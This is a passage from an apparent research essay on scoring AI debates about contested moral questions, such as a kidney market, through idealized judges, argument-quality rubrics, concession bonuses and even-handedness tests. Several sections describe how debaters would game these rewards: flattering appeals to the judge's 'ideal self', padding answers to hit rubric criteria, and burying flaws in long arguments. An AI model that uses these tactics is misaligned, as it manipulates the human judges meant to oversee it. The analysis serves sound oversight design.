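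Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake is not really a desire for the thing as it is. Someone might want to marry their high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible. He also describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The organizers clean the person's palate between flavors and vary the order, and nobody involved needs to know the answer in advance. They take these precautions to give the person an accurate impression of each flavor, which doesn't require assuming that one flavor is objectively the best. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

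Sobel's reply justifies less than most idealizers want. It gives the designer a good reason to correct the kidney judge's false beliefs about sellers' health and to help the judge imagine dialysis accurately, but no obvious reason to make the judge dispassionate or impartial. A passionate person can still understand what an operation involves. Sobel says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't be relied on to produce an accurate forecast.

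Enoch's dilemma is also less of a threat to a scoring rule than to a theory of value, because a designer can use an idealized verdict as evidence of the right answer without claiming that it makes the answer right. Anyone who believes in independent moral truths can justify idealizing the judge as Enoch would, on the ground that better conditions make a judge more likely to find those truths. They still need a reason to think the favored conditions do this, which is hard to get without an answer key.

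### Who chooses the conditions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had treated idealization as his best guess about the nature of value, came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. One problem he raises is circularity. People's values are tangled, and untangling them could produce many different results, so something has to make one procedure the right one.

The judge's present preferences may not be a good enough basis for choosing an idealization procedure, since the judge may be torn between procedures or favor one that shuts out unwelcome facts. Asking what the judge would choose if they were better informed and more thoughtful is circular, because it uses an idealized judge to decide how to idealize the judge, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

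The designer could instead require that the person who emerges from a procedure be glad to have gone through it. Carlsmith argues that this is far too easy to satisfy, since brainwashing, like the conditioning that worried Christman, can make people approve of having undergone it. Carlsmith also imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, turns its readers into egoists. The altruist sees the novel as brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. It is unclear whether full information includes having read the novel, and equally unclear whether it includes having read a persuasive debate transcript about kidneys.

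There is also no natural place to stop idealizing the judge. If ten copies of the judge reflected for a thousand years and checked one another's reasoning, a designer could still ask what a hundred copies would find. And if the designer made the judge intelligent enough to take in every fact, the resulting mind might have values the real judge could not understand. The real judge then could not tell whether this mind had seen something important or had gone wrong.

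Carlsmith concedes that vagueness may be tolerable. Different idealized selves might disagree about a lot and still all agree that some choices would be mistakes. This is the best reply to the worry about indeterminacy, and it is enough to support some verdicts. For example, every reasonable idealization of the kidney judge would presumably reject a verdict that depended on an invented statistic.

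Carlsmith's remaining objection is that deferring to an ideal self is passive. Someone who always tries to do what their ideal self would do never decides anything for themselves, and neither does the ideal self if it looks to a further ideal for guidance. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed to think that his idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort. In Carlsmith's view, the friend could reject that self and its values, because what a person would become under certain conditions is one more fact for them to respond to.

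Defenders can reply that people often defer to advisers without giving up responsibility. The kidney judge might decide to listen to a better-informed self about the medical facts but not about the meaning of a gift. But a reward based on p* takes this decision away from the judge, because it trains debaters to push toward the idealized verdict whether or not the judge would accept its authority.

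### Extrapolated values in AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed such a standard in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An advanced AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Gwern notes that this closely resembles full-information theories and suggests that objections to them may apply to it. One reader replied that asking hypothetical people which ethical theory to use is different from adopting a theory that defines a good life by their preferences. Asking them about theories doesn't require anyone to live through every possible life.

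Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, described a more literal version in 2012. He defined an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after extended reflection in a simulated environment. The person would have practically unlimited time and computing power, and could work with copies of themselves and build institutions. Nobody would have to run the simulation, because the AI would reason about how it was likely to end. Christiano has since called idealization a useful heuristic about goodness rather than a definition of it. He favors small improvements, each of which the previous stage would approve, and warns that even the simplest improvement involves a value judgment.

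Anthropic uses a related idea in its written principles for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog (2026) quotes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. If there is a true ethics that binds every rational agent, the company hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any consensus that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their followers endorsed. If there is no such consensus, Claude should follow the document's ideals, as people committed to them would refine them.

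Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, goes further and argues that people should eventually let morally reflective AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. If there are no moral facts, those systems should act like a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would conclude that only total welfare matters, 30% that there is no reason to create extra happy people, and 20% that an extra life is good only above a certain level of welfare. The theories would then have seats in those proportions. A designer could likewise set p* to the share of reflective people who would permit the kidney market, but would need to know that share.

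The essay also addresses the fear that reflection might lead people to alien values. It argues that human values will drift anyway unless someone locks them in, and that people have reason to follow their better-informed selves, just as someone about to drink poison unknowingly has a reason not to. The poison example supports correcting a factual mistake, but it gives much weaker support for following an informed self who has come to care about different things.

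In a companion essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that AI systems could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that AI should find moral truth more easily if it depends on people's attitudes, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. This is true of modest changes in circumstances, since a researcher can tell a judge a fact and observe how the judge responds. But it is false of the idealizations that philosophers have actually proposed, because nobody can observe a judge who knows all the facts.

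The essay describes two ways to proceed without known correct answers. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the improved systems grade their successors, and so on. This works only if people and AI systems can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. It could also stall if an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian turned out to be equally skilled, which the essay accepts is possible.

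The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask the most accurate systems moral questions. The essay acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions might not carry over to moral ones. Simple theories do well in physics, but it isn't clear why a simple view of organ sales should be better than a complicated one. Agreement between systems would be encouraging, but systems trained on much the same human writing could share the same mistakes.

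### Scoring against a verdict nobody sees

No one ever observes the idealized verdict, so any reward has to use a proxy or a prediction. The proxy could be a delayed verdict, the majority view of a group, or the credence a judge reports after the disclosure test. The choice of proxy makes a large difference to the reward. If the designer set p* to the kidney judge's credence three weeks later, 0.45, Debater A's reward would be 0.04. If the designer instead used the credence of 0.50 that the judge reported after learning how Debater A had chosen its story, the reward would be 0.44.

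An AI system could predict p* instead, but small errors would matter. Debater A gains 0.44 if the prediction is 0.50 but loses 0.37 if it is 0.40. A designer who predicts delayed verdicts can check the predictions after three weeks, but can never observe what an ideally informed judge would have said. The designer can test the predictor only on small steps, for instance by having it predict how a judge will respond to one corrected fact and then correcting that fact for real judges. Success would be some evidence that the predictor models the judges accurately, but the full idealization is far beyond anything it was tested on.

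Capable debaters would exploit the gap between the actual judge and the idealized one. Debater A could tell the judge, "If you had spent a week on a dialysis ward, you would agree with me." The judge can't check this, and may be reluctant to disagree with a wiser version of themselves. Brandt excluded the influence of other people's prestige, but a debater who claims to speak for the judge's ideal self also relies on prestige, in a form that flatters the judge.

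Debaters can also choose the idealization that suits them. Debater A might say that a clear-headed judge would set disgust aside and count the lives saved, while Debater B might say that a sympathetic judge would feel what the seller feels. Firth's list includes both a dispassionate temper and complete powers of imagination, so each debater could cite a trait from it. Debaters could also exploit a predictor trained on philosophical writing. If it associated abstract language with careful reflection, they would learn to imitate the abstract language of philosophers.

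The most manipulative move is to dismiss the judge's resistance as bias. When the judge says that selling organs still seems wrong, Debater A can answer that this reaction is squeamishness that an ideal judge would have outgrown. Debater A can then treat any further objection as more evidence of squeamishness. Sometimes the charge is fair, since people have prejudices they would reject on reflection. But a debater who makes it should have to name something that would count against it. For example, if the judge objects equally to selling blood plasma, which involves no major surgery, then squeamishness about surgery can't be the whole explanation.

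Designers can reduce these problems by defining the idealized judge before the debate and barring claims about what that judge would conclude. Debaters could still point out a fact the human judge has overlooked or two of the judge's statements that conflict. Debater A would have to describe the dialysis ward instead of saying how a visit would change the judge's mind.

### Removing known errors

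The objections are strongest against the idea of a complete and perfect judge. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Mark Murphy observes that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape the criticisms of Sobel and Rosati. Williams's version has a more modest requirement, since it requires only the removal of false beliefs. A designer can follow it by listing defects that would disqualify a verdict, without describing a flawless judge.

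For the kidney case, the list might include a false belief about sellers' health, a mistaken idea of what dialysis involves, a contradiction that the judge recognizes as one, and a financial interest in the outcome. A third party can look for each of these, and the judge can usually respond to the correction. "Insufficiently dispassionate" should stay off the list unless the judge agrees beforehand that their feelings on the subject are unreliable.

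The list can work as a veto. After the debate, the judge names the factual claims that the verdict depends on, and a neutral checker looks them up. Suppose the judge relied on Debater A's statement that selling a kidney carries no long-term health risk, and the checker finds it false. The judge learns of the error and reports a new credence. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.48, the verdict reverses and Debater A loses its reward for winning. If it falls only to 0.57, the verdict did not depend on the error and Debater A keeps the reward. Unlike the disclosure test, which examines how the debaters influenced the judge, this check also covers mistakes that the judge brought to the debate.

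The designer must decide what the other debater receives after a veto. If Debater B won, it could notice the false claim, say nothing and leave the checker to find it. Rewarding neither debater is safer, because B then has to expose the error during the debate to gain from it. But if B was about to lose, it would risk little by provoking a veto, so the checker should record who made the false claim and penalize that debater.

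A veto requires far less information than p* does. We only need to know that the judge abandons this verdict when a particular mistake is corrected, not what the judge would conclude after full reflection. But many verdicts will pass, including opposite ones from two well-informed judges, and the veto gives no reason to prefer either. Debaters will also learn to rest their cases on claims that no checker can settle. For example, Debater A could drop the statement about health risks and argue instead that adults own their bodies. If that persuades the judge, there is no factual error for a checker to find.

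## Rewarding the quality of the argument, whatever its conclusion

An argument can fail without containing a factual error. If Debater A says that adults own their bodies and so may sell a kidney, no checker can refute the first part. But the judge can point out that owning a thing doesn't always include a right to sell it, as anyone with a prescription medicine knows. A designer can reward debaters for arguments that survive this kind of scrutiny and disregard which answer the judge ends up accepting. If Q_A and Q_B are the judge's marks for the two cases, the reward is

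r_A = Q_A − Q_B, and r_B = −r_A.

The judge's credences do not appear in the formula, so the debater who loses the verdict can still earn the reward.

People can often recognize a bad argument for a conclusion they accept. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, politics, decision theory and other fields without an answer key, each rated from 0 to 1. One position is that an "ought" can be derived from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to. Two of the critiques are arguments that this derivation fails. One is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The other is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling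 all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her beliefs about what people ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique between 0 and 0.05 overall and the correct one between 0.95 and 1, although both have the same conclusion.

### Marking two arguments about kidneys

Suppose Debater A argues that the country should permit a regulated market in kidneys, because payment would increase the supply and patients die for lack of a kidney. Debater A also argues that adults may sell whatever they may give away, and they may already give away a kidney. Debater A accepts that sellers face some surgical risk, but says that unpaid donors do too and are still allowed to donate.

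Debater B answers that nearly all the sellers would be poor and that rich patients would benefit most. Someone who accepts a serious risk only because they are poor has not freely agreed to it. The state should not enforce agreements that people have not freely made, so it should not permit the market.

The judge then asks each debater about a similar case. Debater A says that people should not be able to sell part of their liver, though they may donate it, because the operation is more dangerous. Debater B says that the army may recruit poor teenagers, because it trains them and pays them a pension. The judge gives these invented marks:

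| Part of the rubric | What the judge asks | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Are they true, or likely to be? | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moral premises | How plausible are they in general? | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Relevance | Do they bear on the question? | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Inferential support | If they were true, how far would they support the conclusion? | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Response to objections | Does the debater answer the most serious ones? | 0.7 | 0.2 |
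| Consistency | Does the debater apply its principle to like cases? | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Debater A's moral premise is much too broad, since parents may give up a child for adoption but may not sell one. Debater A also drops the principle as soon as the judge mentions livers. Debater B's remark about rich patients plays no part in the argument. Debater B's premises cover only poor sellers, while the conclusion covers everyone, and Debater B never mentions the patients who die waiting. The army's pension is a relevant difference, but a regulated market could offer sellers a pension too.

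The average mark is 0.70 for Debater A and 0.63 for Debater B. But an argument needs all of the first four parts, and a good reply to an objection does not repair a bad premise. Multiplying those four marks gives 0.32 for Debater A and 0.35 for Debater B, which puts Debater B ahead. Multiplication seems to better reflect how arguments fail, and the last two parts can then adjust the total. Cooper and colleagues similarly multiply a critique's centrality (how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks) by its strength (how far it refutes those claims).

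*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) divides argument quality into cogency, reasonableness and effectiveness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The first four parts of the rubric cover cogency. An argument is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue, partly by dealing with counterarguments. The last two parts mostly cover reasonableness. An argument is effective if it persuades its audience.

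The rubric should leave out effectiveness. A judge who scores an argument's persuasiveness is reporting how far it moved them, so the designer ends up rewarding the verdict again. Clarity is harder to exclude. Wachsmuth and colleagues place it under effectiveness, but nobody can assess an argument they do not understand. Cooper and colleagues address this by asking whether a careful reader can work out exactly what the text means, however hard it is to read. Their test gives full marks for clarity to a dense but rigorous proof, but not to a smooth paragraph that could mean several things.

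### The case for grading reasoning

Most research on the moral competence of language models has graded verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested what models decided. Of the 69, 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, such as the majority view of crowd-workers, while 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range that sensible people might accept.

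Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral problems, so there is no single answer to match. Combining many people's answers does not produce one, because different methods give different results and the combined views can contradict one another. They would rather hold AI systems to the standards people hold each other to in a pluralistic society, such as giving adequate reasons and treating similar cases alike. They recommend breaking a justification into steps and comparing each step with the work of human experts.

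They also found that no paper had checked whether a model's stated reasons had actually produced its verdict. This matters less in a debate with assigned sides, where everybody knows the debater would have argued the opposite if told to, and the judge is grading the case as a teacher grades an essay on a set topic. It matters more once the trained model gives its own advice, since it may have learned to write good justifications for answers it reached in some other way.

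*MoReBench* (2025) grades moral reasoning with a rubric. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every list. A criterion for the kidney case might be that the answer discusses whether poverty undermines consent. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An AI judge then decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

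To test whether the criteria favored particular conclusions, one group of experts wrote a high-quality case for a randomly assigned conclusion on each of 30 dilemmas, and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. There was no sign that the criteria favored one side, though a sample of 30 could easily miss a bias of several points.

On average, the AI models tested in 2025 met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. Their scores were almost uncorrelated with results on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so a model that reasons well about checkable problems may still be a poor judge or debater on moral ones.

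A rubric can also favor a conclusion without anyone intending it. *MoReBench* penalizes illegal recommendations, which is sensible for a chatbot advising one person. But in a debate about changing the law, a judge who applied this criterion literally could mark a debater down for proposing something that is currently a crime.

### Whether judges can ignore the conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from the premises. People accepted 89% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones.

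So people did notice validity, since they accepted more valid than invalid arguments whether or not the conclusion was believable. But believability made a bigger difference for invalid arguments than for valid ones, which suggests that people scrutinize an argument mainly when they dislike its conclusion. The kidney judge started at 0.30, so they would probably have missed a gap in Debater B's reasoning that they would have caught in Debater A's. One remedy is to have both opponents and supporters of the market score each argument and then average their scores, so that their biases partly cancel. Another is to show the judge the same reasoning about a subject on which they have no opinion.

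Giving judges time to think might also help them distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene told people about a brother and sister who had consensual sex with contraception, and gave them either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a risk here. The weak one was that the act would increase the amount of love in the world. People who answered immediately responded similarly to both arguments. Those who had to wait two minutes were more accepting of the act after the strong argument than after the weak one. But the study used only one story and one pair of arguments, and later replication attempts have not firmly established the result. A designer should test a compulsory pause on their own judges before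 relying on it.

The evidence from trained raters is more encouraging. Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, then spend seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. The raters were told not to change a mark merely because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained afterwards. In one case the raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct, but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Most of their early disagreements came from reading a text differently.

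One of the three disagreements that survived is more worrying for moral debates. The position was that a lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and said it was odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. The raters' marks for strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. They had tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but Cooper and colleagues accept that the raters' own intuitions influenced the marks for arguments of this type. Debates about kidneys contain many such examples. A judge who disagrees with Debater B's conclusion can probably still assess the logic fairly, but will find it much harder to be fair about moral premises they reject.

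### How far experts agree on quality

Even experts who share a field and its aims may disagree about quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence, but still around chance for those held with less confidence.

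Researchers who agree only 68% of the time may still be fairly accurate individually. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% then corresponds to a p of 0.8, and the 53% before discussion corresponds to a p of about 0.62. If marks for moral arguments were equally noisy, averaging several judges would still give a useful signal. However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and judges who share a prejudice would tend to agree by making the same errors.

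The reasons for disagreement also matter to a designer. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which discussion can resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Judges of the kidney debate would surely differ in their weighting too. Two of them could give identical marks on every part of the rubric and still disagree about which case was better, because one cares more about consistency and the other about answering objections. The designer can set the weights in advance, but that means deciding what makes a moral argument good.

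For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. This filter would have excluded close contests, and a debate between two capable systems is likely to be close.

AI judges did worse on the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were near chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its low-effort setting, but did not reliably help the other models tested this way. Research proposals are not moral arguments, but these results give little reason to rely on an AI judge's marks without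 checking them against people's.

### Writing for the marks

A debater can score well by using true premises and valid reasoning but leaving out inconvenient facts. Debater A might accurately report how many patients die waiting and argue carefully that saving them matters, but never mention what happens to sellers. The judge can penalize this only if the rubric covers objections that nobody has raised, and then the judge has to think of them. Debater B has a strong incentive to supply the missing facts, but it will also leave out whatever hurts its own case.

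Debaters will also learn what the rubric rewards. If it gives marks for responding to objections, they will pick feeble objections and answer them at length. If it lists considerations, as *MoReBench* does, they will mention as many as they can. In that study, the smaller models in several families outscored the larger ones, possibly because they wrote out more intermediate steps and so met more criteria. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a corrected score, which divides a model's average score by the average length of its answers in thousands of characters. A model that averages 0.60 in 2,000 characters then gets 0.30, and one that averages 0.25 in 500 characters gets 0.50. A debater trained on the corrected score would probably write terse lists of considerations with no reasoning to connect them. Giving both debaters the same word limit seems better, because it removes the advantage of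 length without rewarding brevity.

Polish is harder to remove. It can reflect effort instead of merit, which may be why GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that models had written against their own beliefs. A critique can also sound right because it resembles a familiar objection. Claude Opus 4 gave an overall score of 0.9 to the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument and praised its precision, apparently because accusing someone of smuggling in an "ought" is a standard objection. A debater trained on that judge's scores would learn to make standard objections whether or not they applied.

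The hardest arguments to mark are those too long for anyone to check. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI researchers staged in 2019 between people arguing about tricky physics problems. The dishonest debaters often broke a problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. They also used words vaguely and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. To stop this, the researchers let a debater question separate copies of the opponent that could not coordinate their answers. A dishonest debater then had to settle the details beforehand or risk contradicting itself.

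A dishonest debater could still present a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere in it. The opponent might know the flaw existed but be unable to find it, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show what was wrong with it.

In the kidney case, Debater A's estimate of the lives saved might depend on forty steps. If each step independently has a 0.98 chance of being right, a judge who scores the steps one by one will give an average of 0.98. But the chance that all forty are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45.

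*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a reply in which one debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. If the prover disputes a probability, the debate continues on that claim. Debater B, as the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It can give every step a probability of 0.98, which implies that Debater A's whole estimate is more likely wrong than right. Debater A, as the prover, then has to show that a particular probability is too low.

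The guarantee that honesty can win holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. The forty-step argument is not stable, since raising each probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the overall probability from 0.45 to 0.67. Debater A would have to find a more stable argument, which is probably what a judge should want. The method helps less with moral premises. Nobody can determine by investigation how probable it is that an adult may sell whatever they may give away, so Debater B's estimate would be one more opinion for the judge to assess.

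### When a conclusion counts against an argument

Logic limits how far a judge can mark arguments without regard to their conclusions. The conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as probable as its premises combined. A judge with a credence of 0.60 in permitting the market therefore can't consistently give more than 0.40 to the combined premises of a valid argument against it. Nor can the same judge find the combined premises of two valid arguments very likely if their conclusions are opposed. This limit doesn't apply to arguments that merely offer some support for a conclusion, or to rubrics that check which considerations an argument covers. That is how experts on opposite sides could both do well on *MoReBench*.

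Philosophers often reject a premise because of what it implies. The best objection to Debater A's principle was that it would let parents sell their children. A judge who raises this objection uses an abhorrent conclusion as evidence against a premise, which a rule against considering conclusions would forbid. Snoswell and colleagues want to move attention from verdicts to reasoning, but they still say that a reasonable agent's verdicts must fall within an acceptable range.

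But a judge who is always allowed to reason this way can dismiss any unwelcome argument by saying that one of its premises must be false, even if they can't say which. It would help to require the judge to name the premise they reject and mark down only that premise. They must then give it the same low mark when it supports a conclusion they like. For example, a judge who rejects the principle that people may sell whatever they may give away can't accept it later in a debate about selling hair.

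It also matters which conclusion the judge appeals to. Almost everyone on both sides of the kidney debate agrees that selling children is wrong, so the judge can count that against a premise without taking sides. Such convictions can be mistaken, since many people once thought interracial marriage was obviously wrong, but a debater should need very strong premises to overturn one. The judge should not use the wrongness of selling kidneys in the same way, because that is what the debaters are arguing about. If the judge held fixed their pre-debate credence of 0.30 in Debater A's conclusion, they could never give the premises of a valid argument for the market a joint credence above 0.30, and Debater A would lose marks simply for disagreeing with the judge.

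## Rewarding concessions, charity and the strongest version of the other side

A debater can make a good argument and still misrepresent its opponent's. Designers can reward three kinds of conduct that help the judge see both positions fairly. In a concession, a debater grants a claim that counts against its own answer. Charity means reading an opponent's unclear words in the most sensible way they allow. A steelman is the strongest version of the opposing position, stated in a way its holders would accept.

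In the kidney case, Debater B makes one concession, that payment would probably increase the number of transplants. B would show charity if it read Debater A's claim that adults own their bodies as applying to organs a person can live without, instead of accusing A of letting people sell their hearts. To steelman A's position, B might have to improve it, for example by proposing that a public agency buy the kidneys and allocate them by medical need. A hadn't mentioned this, and it answers B's own complaint that rich patients would benefit most.

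### What a concession costs

A zero-sum reward for winning penalizes concessions, charity and stating the strongest version of the other side, because anything that helps the opponent hurts the speaker. Conceding a point gives the opponent a premise, reading an argument charitably means giving up an easy rebuttal, and stating the other side's case well may persuade the judge of it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment had almost stopped conceding by the end of training.

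How much the concession lowers B's reward depends on how designers compute it. Suppose judges' average credence in permitting the market is 0.60 when they read the full transcript and 0.55 when they read it without B's concession. The concession lowered B's credence reward by 0.05 and its shift reward by 0.405 − 0.201 ≈ 0.20. It did not change B's win reward, since B would have lost at 0.55 too. But B could not have known that beforehand, and a concession of the same size would have lost B the debate if it had moved the judge from 0.48 to 0.53.

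Under the shift reward, a bonus of 0.20 would fully compensate B. A smaller one will often do, because A might prove the point anyway. Let c be the cost of conceding, q the probability that A would otherwise establish the point, and h the extra damage to B if the judge sees that B denied something true. Conceding costs c, while holding out costs q(c + h) on average, so the bonus has to be at least

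b = c − q(c + h).

If c is 0.20, q is 0.5 and h is 0.10, a bonus of 0.05 is enough. If q rises to 0.8, b is negative and B should concede without any bonus. If only B knows about the weakness, q is zero and the bonus must be at least c. The judge needs this kind of concession most, because no one else will reveal the weakness.

### Ways to measure fairness to an opponent

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject, much as a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation in Alan Turing's original test. In a debate on kidney markets, supporters of the markets would read a mixture of statements by fellow supporters and by imitators, including debater B, and judge which were genuine. If they accepted 80% of the genuine statements and 60% of B's, B's score could be the ratio of the two, 0.60/0.80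 = 0.75.

This test catches caricatures, but it rewards typical statements of a view more than strong ones. B could pass by copying the slogans and weak arguments that supporters often use, and its proposal for a public agency might fail because few supporters have heard of the idea. Designers who want steelmen should also ask supporters whether the statement is better than the one they would have written.

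Supporters who answered yes would confirm that B had followed the first of Rapoport's rules, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) and named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes they had put it that way. The critic should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, then mention anything they have learned from the target, and only then object. In a debate with turns of 150 or 200 words, the first three steps could use up a whole turn, so designers should give them a separate word allowance.

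Charity is harder to measure, because a debater can always claim afterwards to have meant something more sensible. A designer could show A's ambiguous sentence to a separate copy of A that has not seen B's reply, and ask what the sentence means. B's reading is fair if it matches the copy's answer. Judges shouldn't give extra credit for a more generous reading, which might hide a real mistake.

Judges in the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl, a competition for American university students, have long scored this kind of conduct. A moderator asks the teams about a case they have studied, and a panel of judges questions them. The teams compete for marks but do not have to take opposite sides. The National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2025) encourage teams to think of themselves as on the same side, and to listen to the other team so that they can "affirm, supplement, or build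 on their argument".

One of the university competition's criteria is deliberative thoughtfulness. The organizers, the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics (2025), ask whether a team shows "awareness and thoughtful consideration of different viewpoints", especially those that would matter to people who disagree. On a judge's score sheet published by the University of Miami, a nearly identical question is worth 10 of the 30 points for a team's presentation.

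If designers scored AI debaters only on thoughtfulness, B would lose no reward by conceding, because the verdict would not affect its score. But debaters who were free to agree would have little reason to look for each other's errors, which debate relies on them to do. Rewarding thoughtfulness therefore works better alongside another criterion than in place of it.

### How fairly AI systems treat opposing views

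*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an automated test of whether a language model gives equally good help to both sides of American political disputes. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analyses and funny stories. The two requests in each pair came from opposing points of view. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

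Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The test also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views, such as with a caveat or counterargument. Opus 4.1 did this most often, in only 46% of its answers. A model can therefore be even-handed by arguing equally one-sidedly for every side, which is roughly what it has to do in a debate with assigned sides.

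Later Claude models scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. The gain came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. The refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models in October 2026. In the site's own small test, GPT-6 Luna, a model from another company, declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbor in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10.

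These scores show that the best models will argue for either side with similar effort, but not that people on either side would recognize their own views in the result. Anthropic lists passing the ideological Turing test among its aims for Claude, but an AI grader scored the answers, not people who hold the views. AI graders at least tend to agree with each other. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. But graders that agree can still miss the same flaws, and graders can also differ about what counts as fair. According to the appendix to Anthropic's report, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of neutral-looking answers that had not really engaged with the request, while Claude failed them.

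*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) bears on whether models can represent a moral outlook from the inside. Researchers instructed models to adopt particular moral values and then measured their political positions. Models told to value care or fairness tended to move toward the libertarian left, and those told to value authority or purity tended to move toward the authoritarian right, as research on people would predict. The size of the shift varied a lot with the value and the phrasing. Taking the expected political position is also much easier than writing something that a believer in purity would accept as their own view.

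The other study, *Framing the Narrative* (2026), gives a reason to test steelmen on several audiences. It reports that ten models adjusted their stance to the user's language. Replacing only the contested terms in a question with the other side's terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building one side's premises into the question moved it by 1.14. The change in terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. A model asked about "organ selling" might therefore make a weaker case for the market than one asked about "compensating donors".

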